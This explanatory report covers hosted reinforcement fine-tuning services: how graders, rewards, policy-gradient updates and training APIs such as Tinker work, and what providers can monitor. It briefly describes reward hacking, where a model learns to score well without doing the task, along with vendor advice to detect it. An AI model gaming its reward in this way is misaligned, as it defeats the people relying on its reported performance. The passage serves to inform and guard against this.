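# Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning services: how they work, what skill they still require, and what their providers can monitor

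## What is a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service?

A hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service is a cloud service that lets a customer retrain an existing language model by scoring its answers. The customer supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, and the provider supplies the graphics processors (GPUs) and the software that spreads the training over them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a service inside Bedrock, its platform for AI models. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, runs one called Tinker, and the model-hosting companies Fireworks AI and Baseten have their own. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has closed its version to new customers and is winding it down.

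### Weights, and two ways of changing them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The layers take in text as numbers and produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model's abilities depend on the values of its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection introduced in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters.

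Developers first set a model's weights through pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the model predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights for a narrower purpose, with far less computing. The model a customer starts from is called the base model, even if its developer has already turned it into a chat assistant.

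Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Suppose a software company wants a model to fill in security questionnaires from prospective clients, using the company's written security policy to give each question a verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review". Staff write the correct answer beside each question, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. This method suits tasks where people can write enough good answers. It works less well when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, because someone then has to write out the reasoning too.

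In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be code that compares the model's verdict with the right one, a set of tests that runs a program the model has written, or a second language model with scoring instructions. The customer therefore needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to write one. This saves little work on the questionnaire, since staff must record the right verdict either way. It saves much more in programming, where a single set of tests accepts any program that works.

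### One training cycle

One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy covers only encryption of stored data, so the right verdict is "needs review".

The cycle begins with sampling, in which the service gives the model the question eight times. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Suppose five rollouts answer "yes", one answers "no" and two answer "needs review", which is the correct verdict. The grader gives the two correct rollouts a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0.

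The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. For every answer, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of that answer (the gradients). It multiplies these gradients by the answer's reward minus the average, adds up the results and moves the weights slightly in the resulting direction. "Needs review" becomes more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it, and "yes" becomes less likely. The updated model then gets the next questions, and this continues until the data run out or the customer stops the run. Bedrock uses a method of this family called Group Relative Policy Optimization, whose usual form also rescales the scores within each group and limits how far one step can shift the probabilities.

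If all eight answers are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. For that reason AWS, in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, advises customers whose base model always scores zero to begin with supervised fine-tuning, and says reinforcement may be unnecessary once scores pass 95 per cent. The update also doesn't take into account how the model reached an answer, so "needs review" earns the same reward whether the model guessed it or read the policy properly. This is a good reason to score the written explanation as well as the verdict, as OpenAI does with a similar task in its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

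Rollouts grow much longer when the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. It issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained an open model to repair real software projects. A single rollout could last up to 200 turns before the project's own tests determined the reward.

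### What a team must run if it does this alone

When the model is small and its answers are short, one machine can run the whole process, using the same GPUs alternately for sampling and training. This becomes difficult with larger models and longer answers.

Sampling takes most of the time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of training software by a company that distributes open models, gives the example of a single update that uses 512 rollouts, with eight answers to each of 64 questions. One Nvidia H100 GPU running a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 14 minutes to generate them if each answer is 2,000 tokens long, and 3.7 hours if each is 32,000 tokens. Meanwhile, the GPUs set aside for training are idle. Hugging Face found that the developers of sixteen open-source libraries had converged on the same solution, in which one pool of GPUs samples continuously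 while another trains continuously, with a store of finished rollouts between them.

Each pool has its own copy of the model, so every update leaves the sampling copy out of date. The team has to send the new weights across and decide what to do with rollouts that began under the old ones. Senghaas and colleagues swap in the new weights mid-answer and discard any rollout that spans too many versions of the model. According to Hugging Face, the transfer takes a fraction of a second with the most common method. It takes longer at the largest scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 12 seconds per weight update, with 110,000 rollouts in progress at once.

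The questionnaire task needs no sandboxes, but any task in which the model runs code does. A sandbox is an isolated container where the model's commands cannot damage anything outside. For the programming problems in INTELLECT-3's training, Prime Intellect kept more than 4,000 sandboxes open at once. Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, was too slow at that scale. Commands that should have taken milliseconds took as long as 2.5 seconds, so the team wrote its own routing layer.

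Parts of the system also fail during training. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an agent-training run with a probability of 0.5 per cent, and because each rollout has many steps, the faults reached about 9 per cent of rollouts. When a sampling engine crashed, the system needed about 30 seconds to notice and another 38.5 to rebuild the engine before it could regenerate the lost answers. Faults can also spoil the training data. In one example, the model received an injected out-of-memory error as if it were an ordinary result, took it for part of the task and changed its next action, which spoiled that training example. Most teams try to limit such damage by separating the components. One of the design rules in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, is that the sampling engine, the tool environments, the graders and the trainer should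 each be able to fail and restart without the others.

Finally, the team must regularly save copies of the trained parameters, called checkpoints, so it can restart after a crash and compare versions, since the last one is not always the best. INTELLECT-3's checkpoints took up several terabytes.

Prime Intellect used 512 GPUs in 64 machines over two months, including experiments and a supervised stage. Reflection's main reinforcement run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Both companies were building general-purpose models, and a firm with a stack of questionnaires would need a tiny fraction of that hardware. But once its model outgrows one machine, it needs most of the same parts and someone who can repair them. Thinking Machines Lab writes in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that this sort of training used to require hiring an infrastructure team,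 finding GPUs and debugging failed runs. The company sells the alternative, so it has an interest in describing the work this way, but the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* also places "most of the engineering pain" there.

Hosts take over most of the work of reinforcement fine-tuning. The amount depends on whether the service runs its own training algorithm from start to finish (a managed service) or provides basic operations for the customer's code to call (a training API).

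| Job | Managed service | Training API |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for sampling and for training | Host | Host |
| Moving new weights to the sampling GPUs | Host | Host |
| Recovery from hardware failures | Host | Host |
| Storing checkpoints | Host | Host, when the customer's code asks for one |
| Sandboxes for tools | Varies by service | Customer |
| Training algorithm | Host | Customer |
| Grader | Customer writes it, host runs it | Customer writes and runs it |
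| Tasks and data | Customer | Customer |

### Managed services and training APIs

A managed service takes a set of prompts and a grader and returns a fine-tuned model. In Bedrock, the customer either writes the grader as a short program or has another model act as judge, and AWS handles the rest. When AWS extended the service to more models in February 2026, it promised improvement "without requiring deep machine learning expertise". OpenAI and Fireworks AI built their services to the same design. Fireworks stopped accepting new managed reinforcement jobs on 1 October 2026. In its *Changelog* (2026), the company calls this a pause and directs customers to its training API. Seventy older models that it had offered for fine-tuning only through the managed route can no longer be trained on Fireworks.

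A training API offers a few operations over the network, and the customer writes the program that calls them. Tinker's four main operations sample from the model, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state. The customer's program can run on a laptop with no GPU, and it sets which questions to ask, how to score the answers and what formula turns the scores into an update. Baseten offers a closely matching set of operations. This design gives customers more control but less convenience, which Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in its documentation for *Tinker*, describing it as "not a magic black box". Choosing between a training API and managed training is more a commercial decision than a technical one for providers, since they can sell both on the same machines. In *Own Your AI*, Fireworks AI offered managed training to machine-learning engineers and the API to research teams.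 For product teams, it added a conversational agent that picks the base model and runs the training from a description of the task.

### Open and closed base models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A closed-weight model's parameters stay with its developer, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Bedrock offers both kinds, including the closed-weight Nova 2 Lite from Amazon and the open-weight Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Tinker offers only open-weight models, which range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

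Customers who fine-tune a closed model never receive the trained weights and depend on the provider to keep serving them. OpenAI, for example, will run its customers' fine-tuned models only until it retires the base models underneath. Tinker's customers, who fine-tune open-weight models, can download the trained weights and run them anywhere. A provider that serves the finished model can keep filtering its inputs and outputs, and can switch it off. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can do neither, so its safety checks must work before or during training. If one host refuses a customer, the customer can also take an open-weight model to another host or train it on rented GPUs.

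Many hosted services train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, instead of retraining all of a model's weights. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the base model and adds the adapter's effect to that of the frozen weights. Because adapters are small, a host can move them quickly between its training and sampling GPUs and serve many customers' adapters from one copy of the base model. Fireworks AI says full-parameter training can change behaviour in ways an adapter cannot. Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service trains only adapters, believes LoRA performs as well as full-parameter training for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning.

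With a hosted service, the provider runs the training infrastructure, and the customer supplies the tasks and the grader and, under a training API, the algorithm. How much does this lower the skill a person needs to retrain a capable model successfully? And can a provider that runs every update on its own GPUs, but did not choose the data or write the reward, notice when a customer is training a model to do harm, and stop it?

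## What happens when a customer uploads prompts and a grader?

OpenAI's guide containing the security-questionnaire task gives the clearest published account of a managed job. The service worked only on o4-mini, an April 2025 model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. OpenAI switched o4-mini off in October 2026, so customers can no longer start jobs there. But Microsoft built its own service to the same design, and AWS accepts job requests in the same format.

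### From upload to finished model

A job began with two files of prompts, one for training and one for testing. Each line held a question and the information the grader needed to score the answer. For the question about encryption in transit, this information was the correct verdict ("needs review") and a sample explanation. The model received only the question.

This is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning files, where the right answer appears as the assistant's reply and the model learns to reproduce it. Microsoft's *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. To convert it for reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer moves "Paris" from the conversation to a separate field for the grader.

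OpenAI accepted up to 50,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. It advised customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred prompts, enough to find out whether the method helps. Its software screened both files before training began.

The customer then defined the grader. For the questionnaire, the customer also supplied a template that made the model put its verdict in one labelled field and its explanation in another, so the grader could find each part. The labels are easy to get wrong. Microsoft warns that if the grader looks for a field named "capital" and the data file calls it "reference_answer", the job will fail silently or produce wrong scores.

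The customer started a job by submitting a web form or an API request that named the files, the grader and the base model. OpenAI's software then repeatedly sampled answers, scored them and updated the model, while the customer watched the average reward on a dashboard. The training reward covered only the prompts in the latest step, so it could jump because the prompts had changed rather than because the model had learned. The validation reward was steadier because it covered the whole test file.

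OpenAI's guide includes a log entry from step 10 of a real 20-step job. The grader scored about 500 answers in that step. The training reward was 0.42 and the validation reward was 0.68. On average, the model wrote 3,330 tokens of reasoning and then an answer of about 46 tokens. The step took 12 minutes, so all 20 would take about four hours at that pace. The validation reward came from only 20 answers, so one answer could move it by as much as 0.05, and the customer could have learned very little from a small rise between two steps.

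Even a large rise in score doesn't prove that the model has improved. It may have learned quirks of the training prompts or found a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI told customers to read a representative sample of answers before using the model. According to Microsoft, one typical sign of reward hacking is scores rising while the answers visibly get worse.

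OpenAI saved a checkpoint at each validation step and kept the three with the highest validation reward. A customer could pause the job, try the latest checkpoint on new questions and resume. Once a model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, the customer could call it under its own name through the same interface as any other OpenAI model.

### How a grader produces the reward

OpenAI gave customers four kinds of grader and a way to combine them. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, offers the same set.

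A string check compares the answer with a reference text and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The customer can require the answer to be identical to the reference or just to contain it. A string check suits a verdict with only three permitted values.

A text-similarity grader measures how much wording two texts share. Customers choose the measure, such as BLEU or ROUGE, which researchers devised to judge machine translations and summaries. Shared wording is a poor guide to meaning. "Data is encrypted in transit" and "data is not encrypted in transit" differ by one word, so a model that got the facts backwards could still earn a high score.

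A Python grader runs a program that the customer has written. Microsoft's guide to the method uses a puzzle in which the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The data file lists one solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. A string check would reject 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9, which also makes 100, but a few lines of code can calculate the result and accept both. On Foundry, the program can run for up to two minutes on one processor core, without network access. It can use the mathematics and chemistry libraries that Microsoft installs, but it can't look anything up or consult another model.

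A model grader, a second language model that scores answers, can handle free text but may give the same answer different scores at different times. Microsoft advises customers to use string checks or code when those are enough. For tasks that need a model, it suggests starting with the cheapest of its GPT-4.1 judges and moving to a larger one once the scoring instructions are stable.

A multigrader combines the scores from other graders in a formula, which can use ordinary arithmetic and functions such as minimum and maximum. OpenAI's example for the questionnaire is a multigrader:

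reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation

The first term, *compliant*, comes from a string check and is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second, *explanation*, comes from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o receives the security policy of Copernicus, the fictional company in the example, the sample explanation, and o4-mini's explanation, and gives a score on a five-level scale from 0 to 1.

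OpenAI's scoring instructions include graded example explanations for the question about encryption in transit. The table shows three of them, the first paraphrased, each with a verdict that might accompany it.

| Verdict | Explanation | Compliant | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | The policy covers stored data; a review must confirm encryption in transit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
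| needs review | "All data is protected with encryption." | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| yes | "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

OpenAI describes its update only as a policy-gradient method. One simple method of this kind subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and it shows roughly what would happen. The average here is 0.625. The careful answer scores 0.375 above the average, so training makes it more likely. The answer with the wrong verdict scores 0.375 below it and becomes less likely. The vague answer scores exactly the average, so it contributes nothing to the update.

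Without the explanation score, the rewards would be 1, 1 and 0, and training would reinforce the vague answer as strongly as the careful one.

The other answers in a group also affect whether training reinforces a middling one. Suppose the model produces a fourth answer, with the verdict "no" and the explanation "Data is not encrypted in transit", which scores 0 under OpenAI's instructions. The average falls to 0.47, and the vague answer is now 0.16 above it. Training would make the vague answer more likely, although its own score has not changed.

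OpenAI's formula adds the two scores, so it gives 0.25 to an answer that wrongly assures a client about encryption. A company that wanted to give no credit for a wrong verdict could multiply them instead. The three answers in the table would then earn 1, 0.25 and 0, with an average of 0.42, and the vague answer would become less likely. But many more answers would score zero early in training, when the model still gets most verdicts wrong, so the update would have less information to learn from. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2025), Will Hang of OpenAI recommended graded rewards over all-or-nothing ones. Microsoft similarly advises against rewards that are too sparse or too uniform.

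### What the customer cannot change

According to Microsoft's guide, a customer can set how much computing the service spends on exploring different answers, how long the model reasons, how often the service tests the model, and how many passes it makes through the data. If the customer leaves a setting on automatic, the service chooses the value.

The provider controls the rest of the training process. The customer can't replace the algorithm or edit the loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the weights. The customer's code also can't change the training run between updates, for example by adding harder questions as the model improves.

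A service that requires a grader can't support some training methods. In on-policy distillation, for example, a small model writes answers and a stronger model's probabilities correct it token by token, without a grader or a single reward. Fireworks AI listed this method, along with custom objectives, among the things its training API allowed and its managed service did not.

The most important exclusion is long tasks in which the model acts on its surroundings. In OpenAI's public service, the model answered each prompt and the grader scored the answer. The training file could list tools, and the grader could reward the model for requesting the right tool with the right details. This is enough to teach a model to write a correct database query, but not to repair software, which takes many turns of commands and results.

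OpenAI did build a version for such tasks. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that a private test of reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 would include custom tool calls and custom graders. During training, the model called the customer's tools at public internet addresses, according to a summary of an OpenAI talk at an AI Engineer conference. The grader scored the whole attempt, so the final reward could strengthen or weaken early decisions, such as which tool to use, Hang explained. His examples of tools included command lines for coding agents and internal business systems for customer support.

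This arrangement moves work back to the customer, whose tools must handle hundreds of simultaneous attempts. Microsoft gives similar advice for its own service, recommending time limits and careful retry rules because slow responses can trigger many retries. It also says the tools must cover the whole decision. For example, a model that is supposed to refer problems to a colleague needs a tool to check whether the colleague is available and another to send the referral. Otherwise it never learns when a referral makes sense.

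Fireworks' managed service also limited context, the text a model can take into account at once, to 32,000 tokens. A software-repair attempt of 200 turns, the maximum in INTELLECT-3's training, would fit only if it averaged at most about 160 tokens per turn, including the model's reasoning and the output of every command. Fireworks' training API allows up to 524,000 tokens on some models.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Google in late 2026

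Microsoft, Amazon and Google still offer managed reinforcement fine-tuning. The table compares their services with the one that OpenAI is closing.

| Service | Base models | Where the grader runs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | OpenAI's machines | Model retired, platform closing |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Microsoft's machines, or the customer's server in a preview feature | Training on o4-mini lasts until Microsoft retires it |
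| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Lambda, Amazon's service for short programs, or a judge model | Open, with more models added in 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cloud Run, Google's service for running customers' code, or a judge model | Public preview |

Microsoft's service is the most similar to OpenAI's, with the same models and almost the same request format. Microsoft was still expanding it in April 2026, when customers could start o4-mini jobs from thirteen regions at lower rates than before and choose among three new judge models. An "endpoint grader", in preview, sends each answer to a server that the customer runs, which avoids the limits on Python graders.

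Both of Microsoft's base models are old, however. OpenAI has already removed o4-mini from its platform, and on 11 December 2026 it will remove the version of GPT-5 that Microsoft uses. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates. Under its February 2026 policy, training on o4-mini ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and customers can keep running models they have already deployed for one more year.

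Amazon has gone furthest in supporting open-weight models. Bedrock first offered reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova models in December 2025 and added gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B two months later, according to AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. A month after that, AWS extended managed reinforcement fine-tuning to twelve more open-weight models on SageMaker AI, its broader machine-learning platform (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). These range from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

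Amazon also copied OpenAI's interface. The example code in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* loads OpenAI's software library and points it at Amazon's address. Someone who wrote a script for OpenAI's service can therefore reuse much of it, though they have to move the grader to Lambda. They can still train an OpenAI model, but only an open-weight gpt-oss model.

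Google began offering this later, with a first public preview on 15 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Since September, customers have also been able to set up jobs on a web page, where they can test a reward function on sample prompts before paying for a run. Without this test, they would discover a faulty grader only after training had begun.

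Google leaves more settings to the customer than Microsoft does. An example request in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* sets sixteen answers per prompt, fifteen passes through the data, the size of the LoRA adapter, and how far each update moves the model, as a multiple of Google's default. Jobs take from hours to days. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, prompts can include images and sound, and a customer can run supervised fine-tuning first and then continue with reinforcement. Starting with supervised fine-tuning helps when the base model fails every question.

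Google still offers reinforcement fine-tuning only in preview. Supervised tuning of Gemini 3 models became generally available on 19 October 2026, and Google extended it to Gemini 3.8 Flash a month later. Reinforcement fine-tuning remains limited to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while Google's newest models belong to the Gemini 4 family. The models OpenAI's customers could train were also well behind the ones they could use.

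### Why OpenAI and Fireworks withdrew

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning as a limited preview in December 2024 and opened it to developers on o4-mini in 2025. That October, it described the o4-mini version as generally available and said it was refining the GPT-5 version with dozens of customers before a wider release. OpenAI never released the GPT-5 version on its public platform.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the stages of the closure. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini. On 7 May it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

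OpenAI switched off o4-mini and every customer's fine-tuned version of it on 23 October 2026. No other model on the public platform supported reinforcement fine-tuning, so the January deadline matters only to customers doing other kinds of fine-tuning. A company that trained its model in late April had about six months to use it. OpenAI's suggested replacement is GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model that the company would have to steer with prompts.

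OpenAI gave its reasons for the shutdown in an email to developers, which Paul Sawers quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

The point about instructions and formats is a better argument against supervised fine-tuning than against reinforcement fine-tuning. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had told its customers to use reinforcement fine-tuning to improve reasoning and decisions, not style or tone. The point about cost and speed applies to both methods. But OpenAI's customers were comparing a newly released model with a trained version of one more than a year old, so some of the fall in demand may have come from OpenAI's decision not to let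 the public fine-tune newer models.

Outside observers mostly agreed that demand was weak but explained it differently. Sawers, who writes for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, collected several reactions. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, saw the market splitting in two. A few companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor and Cognition, were doing more reinforcement learning than ever with their own specialists and GPUs, while everyone else was improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model they didn't train. Tessl and Arize both sell to this larger group, so their people have a reason to expect it to grow. But the continued use of reinforcement learning by specialists fits with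 the growth of training APIs.

Developers on OpenAI's forum objected mainly to losing what they had paid for. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. The same developer pointed out that customers had never had much choice, since o4-mini was the only model they could use for reinforcement fine-tuning. Another thought o4-mini's retirement date had been "the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed". A third guessed that OpenAI was short of GPUs.

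Some forum users disputed the claim that prompts could replace fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters said that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. This was supervised fine-tuning, and a few forum posts don't show how common this need is. The complaint about lost work is harder to answer, because a customer who trains a closed-weight model has no copy to take elsewhere.

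Fireworks AI withdrew for almost the opposite reason. Its managed service also trained models against a customer's grader, which it called an evaluator and described in *Evaluators* as code that scores answers from 0 to 1. In August 2026 Fireworks made its training API generally available. Its announcement, *Own your intelligence*, said that existing ways of training gave machine-learning teams too little choice of model and method and too little control over the training loop. Fireworks paused managed reinforcement fine-tuning on 1 October. It said customers who moved to the training API could train all the parameters of most current models, whereas the managed service had offered only LoRA adapters.

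Fireworks still runs everything for customers who use supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It stopped doing this for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer's grader and tools are part of the training loop and a fixed service is most restrictive.

The pause has since become permanent. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (removed)*, Fireworks AI says that existing jobs can no longer run or resume, and that it marked any unfinished job as failed. Customers still have the models from completed jobs in their accounts and can deploy them. They can reuse the scoring logic from an old evaluator with the training API, but they now have to write the training loop and the code that collects the model's answers.

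## How does a training API such as Tinker divide the work?

The training loop that Fireworks' customers now have to write is an ordinary Python program that sends requests to the provider's GPUs. Fireworks and Baseten use nearly the same operations as Tinker, under the same names, so explaining Tinker also explains most of what their services do.

### The four calls

The customer's program starts a run by naming a base model and a size for the LoRA adapter. It then carries out most of the run through four calls, following the division of work that Thinking Machines Lab described for Tinker's first anniversary.

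| Call | What the customer sends | What the provider's GPUs do | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| sample | A prompt as tokens, a length limit and other sampling settings | Run the model and draw answers | The answers as tokens, with a log-probability for each token |
| forward_backward | Token sequences, the numbers the loss needs, and the name of a loss | Compute the loss and the gradients | The loss, and the model's current log-probability for each token |
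| optim_step | A learning rate and other update settings | Change the adapter | Confirmation |
| save_state | A name | Store a checkpoint from which training can resume | The checkpoint's address |

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. A token the model was certain to choose has a log-probability of 0, and one it would choose half the time has −0.69. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a long answer is the product of thousands of numbers below 1, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

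The gradients stay on the provider's GPUs. Each forward_backward call adds to the accumulated gradients, and optim_step uses them to update the adapter. A customer can therefore split a large batch across several forward_backward calls and update the adapter once.

Each training example must contain everything the loss needs, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*. The company's *Tutorial 202* uses the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", which is seven tokens, five for the prompt and two for the answer. The program sends tokens one to six as the input and tokens two to seven as the targets, because the model must predict the next token at each position. It also sends six weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so that only the answer affects the training. Baseten warns that its service doesn't make this shift for the customer. A customer who forgot it would train the model to repeat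 the token it had just read.

Reinforcement learning replaces the row of weights with two rows, one for the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded as it generated the answer and one for the advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward for answers to that question. The prompt's tokens have an advantage of zero, which excludes them from the loss.

### One reinforcement learning step

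The standard loop in Tinker's cookbook, the company's public collection of example code, comes down to this:

```
repeat for each step:
    sampler = copy the current weights to the sampling GPUs   # provider
    for each question in the batch:
        answers    = sample(question, 4 times)                # provider
        rewards    = grade(answers)                           # customer
        advantages = rewards - average(rewards)               # customer
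        add tokens, log-probabilities and advantages to data  # customer
    forward_backward(data, loss = "importance_sampling")      # provider
    optim_step(learning rate)                                 # provider
    every 20 steps: save_state()                              # provider
```

If the four answers to one question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The program copies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer and sends the result. The question's reference answer and the grading code stay on the customer's computer.

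Subtracting the average reward can cancel part of a reward. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 05*, a correct answer to a maths problem earns 1, and any answer without its result in a box loses 0.1. A small Qwen model answered "What is 15 * 23?" four times, never using a box, and earned −0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The penalty lowered the average as much as it lowered each reward, so the advantages were −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. An update on these numbers would make the wrong answer less likely and the right ones more likely, but it would not teach the model to box its results. The cookbook's code leaves out questions on which every answer earned the same reward, because all their advantages would be zero.

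### From advantages to gradients

The call to forward_backward names a loss, the formula from which the GPUs compute gradients. The basic one for reinforcement learning comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Importance Sampling*:

L = −Σ exp(log p_new − log p_old) · A

- Σ means a sum over every token in every sampled answer.
- p_old is the probability that the sampling copy of the model gave the token when it drew it.
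- p_new is the probability that the training copy gives the same token now.
- A is the advantage.
- The minus sign is there because optim_step lowers the loss, and the customer wants a higher reward.

The exponential of the difference between two logarithms is a ratio, so exp(log p_new − log p_old) is just p_new divided by p_old.

If each of the four answers in the earlier example is a single token and the two copies of the model agree exactly, every ratio is 1 and L = −(0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The model can still learn, because raising p_new for the first or fourth answer, or lowering it for the second or third, would push the loss below zero, and the gradients point in those directions. But the loss can stay near zero however well the model is doing, so a customer has to follow progress by watching the average reward.

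Now suppose the sampling copy gave the first answer a probability of 0.20 and the training copy gives it 0.24. The ratio is 1.2, so this answer counts for 0.6 in the sum instead of 0.5. The extra weight makes up for the sampler drawing this answer less often than the training copy would have.

Strictly, the correction requires one ratio for the whole answer. Tinker's code instead applies a separate ratio to each token, which is more stable but only approximate when the two copies differ. If every token in a 3,000-token answer had a ratio of 0.999, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 0.05, and the answer would have little effect on training.

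Large ratios also cause problems. *Tutorial 202* gives the two answer tokens in the Paris example an invented p_old of about 22 per cent each, well below the probabilities the model actually assigned them. The ratios are roughly 3 and 2, and with an advantage of 1 the loss is −5.10. The two tokens would therefore affect the adapter's update about as much as five tokens with a ratio of 1.

Tinker has other built-in losses that limit this effect. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) clips the ratio to a range, 0.8 to 1.2 by default, which reduces the loss in the example to −2.40. Once a good answer is 1.2 times as likely as when the sampler drew it, making it more likely no longer lowers the loss, so the answer stops contributing to the update. CISPO has the same limits but uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the log-probability, so a good answer keeps contributing, with at most 1.2 times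 its normal weight. DRO (direct reward optimisation) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between log p_new and log p_old, instead of clipping the ratio.

Thinking Machines Lab suggests starting with importance sampling and switching to PPO or CISPO if training becomes unstable. Training is more likely to become unstable when the customer uses the same answers for several updates, because each update moves the training copy further from the sampling copy.

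### A loss that the provider never receives

Customers can also write their own loss function, and the provider can compute its gradients without receiving the function. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* describes the procedure, which takes two exchanges instead of one.

Suppose a customer wants to train on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The customer's program sends both. The provider's GPUs run the model on them and return the log-probability of every token. Say these add up to −10 for the better answer and −8 for the worse one, which means that the model currently prefers the worse. The customer's function, in a version from *Tutorial 202*, is

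loss = −log σ(0.1 × (better − worse))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here the loss is 0.80.

The customer's computer then calculates how fast the loss would change as each token's log-probability rose. The rate is −0.055 for every token of the better answer and +0.055 for every token of the worse one. The computer sends these numbers to the provider, whose GPUs multiply each one by its token's log-probability, add up the products and compute the gradients of the total. By the chain rule, these equal the gradients of the customer's own loss.

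The method uses about 1.5 times as much compute as a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long. It works for any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of chosen tokens, which covers most of the methods managed services leave out. Fireworks and Baseten offer the same call.

### Training a model to act

In the process described so far, the model answers once and stops. A training API needs no additional kind of call for tasks with many turns, because the customer's program runs the turns.

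*Tuning ANY AI agent with Tinker X Agent-lightning* (Zhang, 2025) gives the code for a simple game in which the model guesses a number between 1 and 100. The program converts the instructions into tokens and calls `sample`. If the number is 37 and the model guesses 50, the program turns the model's tokens back into text, compares the guess with 37, and adds "Too high" to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation in a new `sample` call. This continues until the model finds the number or runs out of turns. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. On each turn, the provider's GPUs only continue a sequence of tokens.

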